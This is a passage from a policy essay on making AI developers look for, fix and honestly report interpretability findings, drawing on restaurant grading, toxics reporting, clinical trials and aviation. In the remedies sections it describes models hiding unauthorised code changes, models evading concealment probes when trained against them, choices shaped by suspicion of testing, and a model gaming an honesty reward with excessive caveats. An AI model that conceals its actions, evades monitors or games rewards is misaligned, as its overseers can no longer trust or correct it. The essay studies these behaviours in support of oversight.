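Los Angeles County offers a much better test, because the inspections stayed largely the same while the information customers received changed. Health officials had inspected restaurants for years. After a television report showed filthy kitchens in November 1997, the county decided that from January 1998 inspectors would give each restaurant a card for its window: A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, B for 80 to 89, C for 70 to 79, and only the numerical score below 70. Cities in the county could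 choose whether to make posting compulsory, and they did so at different times.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used these differences to estimate the effect of the cards on 13,544 restaurants. They fitted the equation

*h = α + β₁m + β₂v + γ₁c₁ + γ₂c₂ + ε*

where *h* is the score at one inspection and *α* is that restaurant's usual level. The variable *m* equals 1 if the restaurant had to post its card and *v* equals 1 if it could choose. The two *c* terms allow for changes in how inspectors scored, and *ε* is whatever remains unexplained. Compulsory posting raised scores by 4.4 points and optional posting by 3.25. A similar equation estimated the effect on revenue.

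| | Compulsory posting | Optional posting |
|---|---|---|
| Average hygiene score | +5.3% | +3.9% |
| Revenue, A grade | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Revenue, B grade | +0.7% | No clear difference from A |
| Revenue, C grade | −1% | No clear difference from A |

Before the hygiene grade cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its score. Afterwards, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year to an average restaurant. The incentive was weaker where posting was optional. Jin and Leslie suggest this was because news reports had stressed the compulsory rule, so many diners probably did not realise that a restaurant without a card might have chosen to hide it. Scores still rose almost as much in those places, which could mean that restaurants disclose willingly once they have a credible standard format. It could also mean that owners were preparing for compulsory posting, and Jin and Leslie warn against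 treating the result as strong evidence either way. In Maricopa County, Arizona, where restaurants have been able to decline a grade since October 2011, not all restaurants disclosed, and those that did were not simply the good ones.

The most famous result was a 20 per cent fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning, but later analysis cast doubt on it. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that one of the state's largest salmonella outbreaks had hit Southern California before the grade cards were introduced, so admissions were already falling from a peak. When they applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect. The original analysis had also assumed that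 food poisoning and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend in the rest of California. Once Ho and colleagues dropped that assumption and accounted for the outbreak, the effect disappeared.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions fell relative to central and northern California, but conceded that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but it doesn't explain the fall that began before 1998. The data may never settle the question, because a few outbreaks cause most admissions, as Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2017) pointed out in an earlier version, *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure*.

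Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or revenues. But Jin and Leslie had relied on the hospital data to show that kitchens were cleaner and that inspectors had not just become more generous. Without that evidence, generosity could explain part of the rise in scores. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge*, which studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, did find rampant grade inflation in San Diego.

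The effect on customers is easier to believe, partly because more than one study has found it. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores online cut intended purchases at low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert about the worst restaurants cut intended purchases there by a further 9 per cent, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to receive another.

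A grade on a model's internals would work like a restaurant hygiene grade only if an independent assessor produced it and buyers saw it when choosing a model. Even the optional grade cards in Los Angeles carried a government inspector's grade, whereas AI developers grade themselves and change the scale between models. Diners also avoid dirty kitchens because they themselves could fall ill, while a company buying a coding agent may care much less about a fault that mainly harms other people.

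### The Toxics Release Inventory

A 1986 law required American manufacturers to report how much of each listed toxic chemical every plant released, but did not limit the amounts. Congress passed it after a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1985, Representative Henry Waxman had estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and industry denounced the estimate as paranoia. The companies' own first reports came to 2.7 billion pounds. Graham and Miller (2001) write in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* that these figures added momentum to the campaign for stricter air pollution law, which Congress passed in 1990.

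Reported releases fell by 46 per cent between 1988 and 1999, mostly in the first five years. Researchers disagree about how much of the fall was real. Companies could estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and could choose the estimation method. Graham and Miller cite a study that attributed half of the reported reductions in waste between 1991 and 1994 to changes on paper. Plants that used less than a threshold amount of a chemical did not have to report it. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, calculated that this exemption might explain up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. If it explained 40 per cent, a reported fall of 50 per cent would correspond to a true fall of 30 per cent.

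De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared plants' reports of their own emissions with readings from the government's air monitors. The monitors did not always show the large drops that plants reported. They also tested the reports against Benford's law, which predicts that in many naturally occurring sets of numbers, about 30 per cent begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit the expected pattern, which suggests that plants were reporting inaccurate estimates. Stricter rules can help. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014) found that the lead figures became more accurate after the Environmental Protection Agency tightened its oversight in 2001.

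There is also good evidence that the reports contained real information. *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health* (Currie and Schmieder, 2008) cites an audit of plants with large changes, in which changes in operations and production explained more than 90 per cent of the reductions in releases. This is compatible with the finding about paper changes, because "waste" also includes material that plants recycle or treat. Currie and Schmieder also found that babies' health was worse in years when their county's reported releases were higher, especially for chemicals thought to harm development. That would be surprising if companies had invented the figures.

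Even when pollution really falls, disclosure may not be the cause. Three pulp and paper plants accounted for 40 per cent of the national reduction in releases to surface water. One had closed, another had cut production because demand was weak, and the third had installed pollution controls under a legal settlement. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) found that oil refineries had become much cleaner, but largely as a by-product of ordinary regulation of other pollutants.

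Bui also doubted that investors had forced the clean-up. Earlier studies had found that polluters' share prices fell when the EPA published its figures, but they treated each company's fall as independent evidence even though all the figures came out on the same day. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant effect on oil companies' share prices. She concluded that disclosure most probably worked through state and local governments, which used the figures to regulate. If the same is true of AI, white-box findings may improve safety more by informing regulators than by alarming customers.

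The choice of measure also affected what companies did. The inventory counted pounds without adjusting for how poisonous each chemical was, so a company could leave the "top polluter" lists by cutting its heaviest releases while still releasing its most poisonous chemicals. Anthropic's count of transcripts where suspicion of a test shaped Mythos 5.2's choices similarly mixes harmless choices with dangerous ones. Using a threshold score for inclusion also creates the problem Bennear found, because a developer could report progress by moving many transcripts from just above the threshold to just below it.

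Somebody also had to explain the figures. In 1998 the campaign group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website where people could enter a postcode and see the polluters nearby. Almost at once, the head of the chemical industry's trade association warned members that they would have to make further cuts. Nobody could build an equivalent site for AI models from today's system cards, because companies use different measures.

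Checking of reported figures remained weak for decades. ProPublica found that a Boeing factory in Oregon had overstated its chromium releases for four years, reporting thousands of pounds because it counted material it had bought as material released into the air. The EPA had asked Boeing about the figures and accepted its answer that they were accurate. When ProPublica contacted the 200 plants that appeared to pose the highest cancer risks, 29 per cent of the 109 that replied admitted errors. Oregon's regulators had the right figure for Boeing because they required companies to show their calculations. In AI, the equivalent of those calculations would be the transcripts, tools and grading rules behind a reported percentage.

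### Clinical trials: a duty without enforcement

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked every trial due to report under the detailed rules that took effect in 2017. Of the 4,209 trials, 1,722 (41 per cent) had reported on time, and 64 per cent had reported either on time or late, according to InSight+. Compliance was not improving, which DeVito and colleagues thought was likely because regulators did not enforce the law.

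The EPA enforced the toxics law more strictly. In the programme's first five years, it carried out more than 3,200 inspections and fined 683 plants for failing to report, as Currie and Schmieder note. The comparison is rough, since trial results take more work to prepare than an estimate of emissions. But it suggests that a disclosure law achieves little if companies see others ignore it without consequence.

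Universities, hospitals and governments broke the reporting rules far more often than companies did, and trials sponsored by the US government were the least likely to be reported on time (Cardiac Interventions Today, 2020). Many of these sponsors had no product to protect, so fear of bad publicity can't fully explain the missing trials. They may have lacked the staff or given reporting a low priority, and a small AI developer could fail to report for the same reasons.

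DeVito and colleagues could count the missing results only because sponsors also have to register their trials, which lets outsiders see that a study exists and notice when its results don't appear. AI developers have no such register of their white-box investigations, so a law requiring them to publish all their findings would be even harder to enforce than the one on trials. The investigations are also much less uniform than trials, which have a planned outcome and an end date. A researcher exploring a model's activations may try dozens of ideas in a day and write up only one.

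### Confidential reports in aviation

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System tries to remove the fear of punishment that stops people from reporting mistakes. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers have been able to report mistakes and near misses in confidence to NASA, which runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details before it publishes a report or warns the industry about a hazard. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, even if it learns of the violation from someone else. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

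The system collects information that a regulator with the power to punish would struggle to get. But because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how often mistakes happen. It is also impossible to say how many accidents the system has prevented, because it covered the whole country from the start, and aircraft, training and traffic control all improved over the same period.

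Pilots have a strong personal reason to report hazards, because they will be on the next flight. Most of the harm from a faulty AI model may fall on people its developer never meets, so immunity alone would give the company less reason to report. Anonymity is also much harder to provide, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. A useful description of how a model concealed its actions might easily reveal whose model it was. Confidential reporting could still suit individual researchers who fear their employer more than the regulator.

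Immunity is also harder to apply to an AI developer. The FAA can usually tell an accidental violation from a deliberate one, but a developer that finds a fault and keeps selling the model falls somewhere between the two. If reporting a fault gave companies immunity for everything that followed, they could file a report and leave the fault unrepaired. Limiting immunity to the discovery would preserve their incentive to fix the fault.

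### The time it takes

Disclosure rules usually start out weak. Graham, who studied the toxics inventory, gives the example of company accounts in *Disclosure Dilemmas*, an essay on AI policy. The American laws of 1933 and 1934 did not at first require a standard format, and they left out railways and banks. The rules improved over decades, as investors came to rely on the figures, as accountants and rating agencies built businesses on them, and as successive crises pushed Congress to act.

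AI may not allow that much time. But developers have one advantage over the factories of 1986, which often had to estimate what they released. A developer can record every activation it chooses to examine and, if it keeps the old model, apply a new measure to it and compare the results.

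## Which rules would reward both looking and telling?

A law that makes developers reveal whatever they find inside their models gives them a reason to look less, but without such a law they can keep bad findings to themselves. A good rule therefore has to improve developers' choices about whether to look for faults, fix them, tell anyone about them, and tell the truth. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the dilemma would disappear if the government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, since it could then demand every result without discouraging the search, but real regulators know too little to do that. Still, there is a good case for some pressure to look, because companies that must disclose what they learn will probably investigate too little. In a version of their model where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, such a company gains only half as much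 from investigating as society does.

### A duty to run set analyses

Product safety law already makes some companies look for dangers in their products. American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, and mattress makers must test how their products withstand a flame for 30 minutes. An AI law could similarly require developers to run a few specified white-box analyses on every new model and report the results, good or bad. A company could then no longer explain its silence by claiming it didn't know of a problem. Sengupta and colleagues argue that mandates, together with outside interpretability audits and public benchmarks, could align developers' economic incentives with safety.

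The same product rules show how a fixed test can become box-ticking. Bicycle makers don't have to test for heavier riders, and mattress makers don't have to find out whether the smoke is toxic. A required probe for lies could leave similar gaps. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, when serious problems persisted despite formal compliance. The researchers called this "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'".

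A regulator could make box-ticking harder by keeping the fixed list of required analyses short, revising it every year and letting an outside assessor choose one more after the model is finished. Developers would report each tool's known error rate along with its results. Because the methods would still be immature, the law should treat a worrying result as a reason to investigate and a good one as weak evidence of safety.

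### Training models to pass

Requiring a measurement also gives developers an incentive to train models to score well on it. If training rewards a low score on a probe for concealment, a model can get the same reward by no longer concealing things or by continuing to conceal them while its activations shift into directions the probe doesn't detect. There are many such directions because each activation is a list of thousands of numbers.

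Something similar has already happened with a reward based on behaviour. Mythos Preview learned to add excessive caveats because they earned a reward meant for honesty. People can also manipulate explanations on purpose. Sengupta and colleagues cite work in which the explanation method SHAP attributed decisions to harmless inputs when they depended on sensitive ones.

A developer can weaken a probe without training on its readings, by retraining until the model passes. Suppose (with invented figures) that 10 per cent of training runs produce a model that conceals things, and that the probe detects 80 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. If the company discards every flagged model and tries again, about 2.3 per cent of the models that pass will be concealing things. This is an improvement on 10 per cent, but the probe can't detect any of the remaining cases. Now suppose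 the company does train on the score, and the probe comes to detect only 10 per cent of the concealing models. About 9.5 per cent of the models that pass will then be concealing things, almost as many as with no probe.

A rule could therefore forbid developers from using the required measurements as a training reward. Anthropic says it never trained Mythos Preview directly on its feature readings, so the restriction looks workable. A ban on responding to the readings in any way would go too far, because tracing a bad reading to a faulty training task is one of the best uses of interpretability. But repeatedly fixing tasks in response to readings also favours models that the tool can't read. An assessor could check for this with probes that the company's training staff have never seen.

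### Confidential reports with limited immunity

A developer would have less reason to avoid looking for problems if reporting a bad finding didn't immediately expose it to lawsuits and bad press. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to pass a law guaranteeing that incident reports stay confidential. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), it argues that existing databases without such a guarantee mostly collect incidents that the media have noticed. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also proposes protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests a deposit that developers pay before joining and get back in stages as they participate in good faith.

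On 4 August 2026, participants in the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a weaker industry scheme, a confidential exchange for lessons from AI security incidents, in the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The exchange has no formal legal protection for companies that disclose damaging details, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), though a security executive at Nvidia reported "very little pushback". In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot who used to work for the United Nations, compares the exchange with American aviation's confidential reporting system. He once reported his own airspace violation to NASA because it had no power to punish him and no commercial stake. The AI exchange, by contrast, is built around participating organisations, with governments as "non-controlling observers". Accascina wants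 individual reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public by default.

Justin Flores, a reader of the article, objected that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray whether or not the pilot reports it, but the public knew nothing of the summer's AI break-ins until the companies chose to disclose them. Flores also doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after those incidents. Accascina answered that the exchange would at least create a common record.

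That answer doesn't help much with white-box findings, which are even less visible to outsiders than a break-in. Confidential reporting should come with a duty to look, and the immunity should cover only the discovery. A company that reported a sign of concealment in a model would face no penalty for finding it, but would remain liable if it released the model without resolving the concern, or if the model harmed someone.

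### Two weeks before a release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in two weeks. A routine white-box check suggests that the model hides unauthorised changes during long coding tasks, but the transcripts are ambiguous, and the researchers put the chance that it really does so at 40 per cent. If it does and the company releases it anyway, the expected loss is $50 million for the company and $250 million for outsiders. Investigating and repairing the model would take five weeks and cost $30 million, mostly because of the delay.

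The check itself costs $1 million and brings $2 million in other benefits, such as exposing faulty training tasks. The company expects a sign like this in one model out of ten. All the figures are invented.

With no rule, the company runs the check because it pays for itself. When the sign appears, releasing on time has an expected cost of $20 million (40 per cent of $50 million), which is less than the cost of the repair, so the company releases the model without disclosing the sign.

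Under a bare disclosure duty, the company must publish whatever it finds. Publishing an unexplained sign of concealment would cost it $40 million in lost sales and legal trouble, while publishing the sign with a repair would cost $10 million. Once it had found the sign, the company would choose the repair, but it can work this out before looking. In one case out of ten, looking would turn an expected loss of $20 million into a certain cost of $40 million, which lowers the average value of the check by $2 million, to −$1 million. The company therefore cancels the check and releases the model without knowing about the sign.

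The third arrangement requires the company to run the check and report the sign confidentially within three days, marked as unconfirmed. The report costs $2 million in staff time. If the company releases the model before resolving the sign, it loses its immunity and expects to pay another $20 million in penalties. The company therefore postpones the release.

| $ million, invented | No rule | Bare disclosure duty | Duty to look, confidential report |
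|---|---|---|---|
| Value of looking, before the check | +1 | −1 | −0.2, but looking is compulsory |
| Cost of releasing on time, once it has found the sign | 20 | 60 | 42 |
| Cost of repairing first | 30 | 40 | 32 |
| What the company does | Looks, stays silent, releases | Doesn't look, releases | Looks, reports, repairs |
| Expected harm to outsiders avoided | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Confidentiality removes most but not all of the company's reason not to look, so the duty to look still matters. The penalty for releasing the model early matters too. If the company expected to pay less than $10 million, it would report the sign to the regulator and release the model anyway.

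The regulator would also need discretion to let some releases go ahead. If the chance that the sign was real were below 10 per cent, delaying the release would do more harm than it prevented. Two weeks would seldom be enough to find out whether the sign was real, judging by how long Anthropic took to deal with its July incidents.

### Access for outside assessors

Outside assessors could help most by checking whether the confidential reports a regulator receives are accurate and complete. Representative Sam Liccardo said that both large developers and safety advocates already backed third-party auditing, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In June, Amodei proposed making third-party testing mandatory, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

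Private assessors may struggle to tell whether a company has avoided looking. Polinsky and Shavell assume that no independent auditor could certify that a company knows nothing about a risk. They think the state is more likely to learn what a company knows, because it can compel testimony under oath and issue subpoenas. Assessors would therefore deter deliberate ignorance more effectively if a regulator could use those powers when an assessor suspected it.

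Developers' fear of leaks is a weaker objection here, because some of the most useful records are not very sensitive. For example, the law could require a developer to log each mandatory analysis before running it and add a one-line result afterwards. A rival would learn little from such a log, but an assessor could see which results the company had left out. The assessor's independence is harder to protect. If developers choose and pay their assessors, lenient ones will get more work, so it might be better for a regulator to assign assessors and pay them from an industry levy.

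### Promises made in advance

A company can also decide how it will respond to a worrying interpretability finding before it has one. It might promise that if two independent probes detect concealment in more than one in 1,000 internal coding transcripts, it will restrict the model's access and call in an assessor within five days. The people writing the promise don't yet know how expensive it will be to keep, so they are less likely to explain away a finding.

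The promises that sixteen companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit were much broader and did not tie any particular reading to a particular response. The companies said they would set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and would not develop or deploy a system if they could not reduce its risks enough, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, welcomed the promises but thought other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

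Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause is a reason to be wary of precise triggers. The promise relied on tests of dangerous knowledge, which were ambiguous, and readings of a model's internals are even more so. A promise that is hard to keep also gives the company a reason to choose a tool that rarely detects problems, or to stop using the tool.

Modest promises would avoid some of this. If the trigger gives a false alarm in one release out of ten, a promised five-week pause would add an average of three and a half days of needless delay per release, while a promised two-day review would add about five hours. The promise should cover the test as well as the response, since otherwise the company can keep it by never running the test.

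### Liability for not looking

Courts could treat a failure to look as negligence. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most other tugboats had none either, but the court compared the cost of a radio with the cost of the lost cargo and found that the tugboat's owner had breached its duty of care. Courts may therefore ask what would have been reasonable, whatever the rest of the industry does. On this reasoning, a developer would be negligent if it skipped a $1 million analysis that would lower the chance of a $300 million loss by half a percentage point, because the analysis would prevent $1.5 million in losses on average.

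*Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI systems, uses the same analogy to argue that companies with safety logs and risk assessments have a duty to act on them. That duty alone would make it legally safer for a developer not to look for problems. If developers also had a duty to look, they would gain nothing by staying ignorant or by failing to act on what they found.

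The comparison with a radio has limits, because everyone agreed on what a working radio was. Someone harmed by a model would also have to show that an analysis would probably have found the fault. The 15 per cent success rate in Anthropic's audit of a model with a planted fault is far below the 50 per cent threshold that a civil court normally applies.

A court could start with methods that developers already use commercially, such as probes for misuse, and expect more as other methods improve. In September 2026 senators were discussing a statutory "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the agency could not determine what would count as "reasonable". That definition would largely determine what white-box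 analysis developers had to do.

Strict liability could give companies more reason to tell customers about risks. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a company pays for accidents that customers could help prevent, and careless customers lose their claims, the company gains by revealing even bad news. A developer that had to pay for files its coding agent deleted would want customers to know when to refuse the agent permission to delete files. This motive is weaker when the likely victims are strangers who can't take precautions.

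### Insurance

An insurer could ask for white-box results before setting a premium, and insurers can often refuse to pay if the applicant lied. That would reward a developer for looking and for telling the insurer the truth, though the public might learn nothing. Kierans and colleagues cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers which found that nuclear operators with thorough records of how they manage risk could reduce their liability and get insurance more easily.

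Insurers would have the least influence over the largest dangers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI loss seen so far, but it treats catastrophic risks as a separate problem. American nuclear law handles a similar problem by capping operators' liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. A cap makes compulsory insurance possible, but as Kierans and colleagues point out, it doesn't limit the harm an accident can do. The operator also saves nothing by preventing damage above the cap, so there would have to be a duty to fix the worst faults, with insurance as a supplement.

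### Protection for people who speak up

A company's own researchers may be the only people who know that a white-box finding exists. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to forbid or punish criticism about risks, including by withholding vested pay
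- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let staff raise concerns openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda was one of the signatories. Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

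The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks they feared involved nothing illegal. Signs of concealment in a model's activations are one example. According to Computer Weekly, OpenAI replied that staff already had an anonymous hotline and a board-led safety committee, and that it had to protect confidential technology from malicious actors. The signatories had largely anticipated the concern about confidentiality, accepting that staff should first use a confidential channel if an adequate one exists.

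California's SB 53 has closed part of the gap. It protects any employee who reports a violation of the act. If a catastrophic risk breaks no law, however, the act protects only reports from staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. It is unclear which employees this includes. It probably includes an interpretability researcher on a safety team, but it might not include one who studies how models do arithmetic and comes across something alarming.

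The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more, protecting employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, health or national security, even if the danger isn't catastrophic. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to fast-track the bill in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

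*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) supports the bill but identifies two gaps that matter for white-box findings. First, an employee who reports a danger would also have to show that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to it. In the release example, the company could argue that a single meeting about the sign was a response. Second, the bill leaves out people who work for outside evaluators, who might see that a developer had reported only its best results. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

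In Europe, people with a professional connection to a developer can already report violations of the AI Act anonymously to the AI Office through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The report has to concern a breach of the law, as in most American states.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Gitau and colleagues want the law to presume retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can show otherwise.

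Whistleblower protection could make companies more cautious about what their researchers study, as some Meta employees say happened after the Instagram leak. Requiring companies to run specified analyses would limit this effect. A researcher may also misread an ambiguous activation and raise a false alarm, but this would do much less damage in a confidential report to a regulator with technical staff than in a leak to the press.

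### How the remedies compare

A duty to look, combined with confidential reporting and immunity that ends at discovery, would probably do the most to make developers look for problems, fix them and report them. Their honesty would depend mainly on assessors backed by legal powers and on employees who can safely contradict the company. The case for this combination rests on theory and experience in other industries, because no government is known to have tried it on white-box findings.

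| Remedy | Look | Fix | Tell | Tell the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare disclosure duty | Discourages | Encourages, if the company looks | Requires | Hard to enforce |
| Duty to run set analyses | Requires, for listed faults | Little direct effect | Requires | At risk from training to the measure |
| Confidential reports, limited immunity | Removes a deterrent | Only if immunity ends at discovery | Encourages, to the regulator | Needs outside checks |
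| Outside assessors | Some pressure, more with legal powers | Some pressure | Encourages | Strong effect |
| Advance promises | May discourage, unless they cover the test | Strong effect once triggered | Only if promised | Little effect |
| Negligence for not looking | Encourages, where methods are proven | Encourages | Little effect | Courts can demand records after harm |
| Insurance | Encourages, if insurers ask | Encourages, up to the cap | To the insurer only | Encourages, if lying voids the policy |
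| Whistleblower protection | May discourage | Indirect pressure | Encourages | Strong effect, where staff know |
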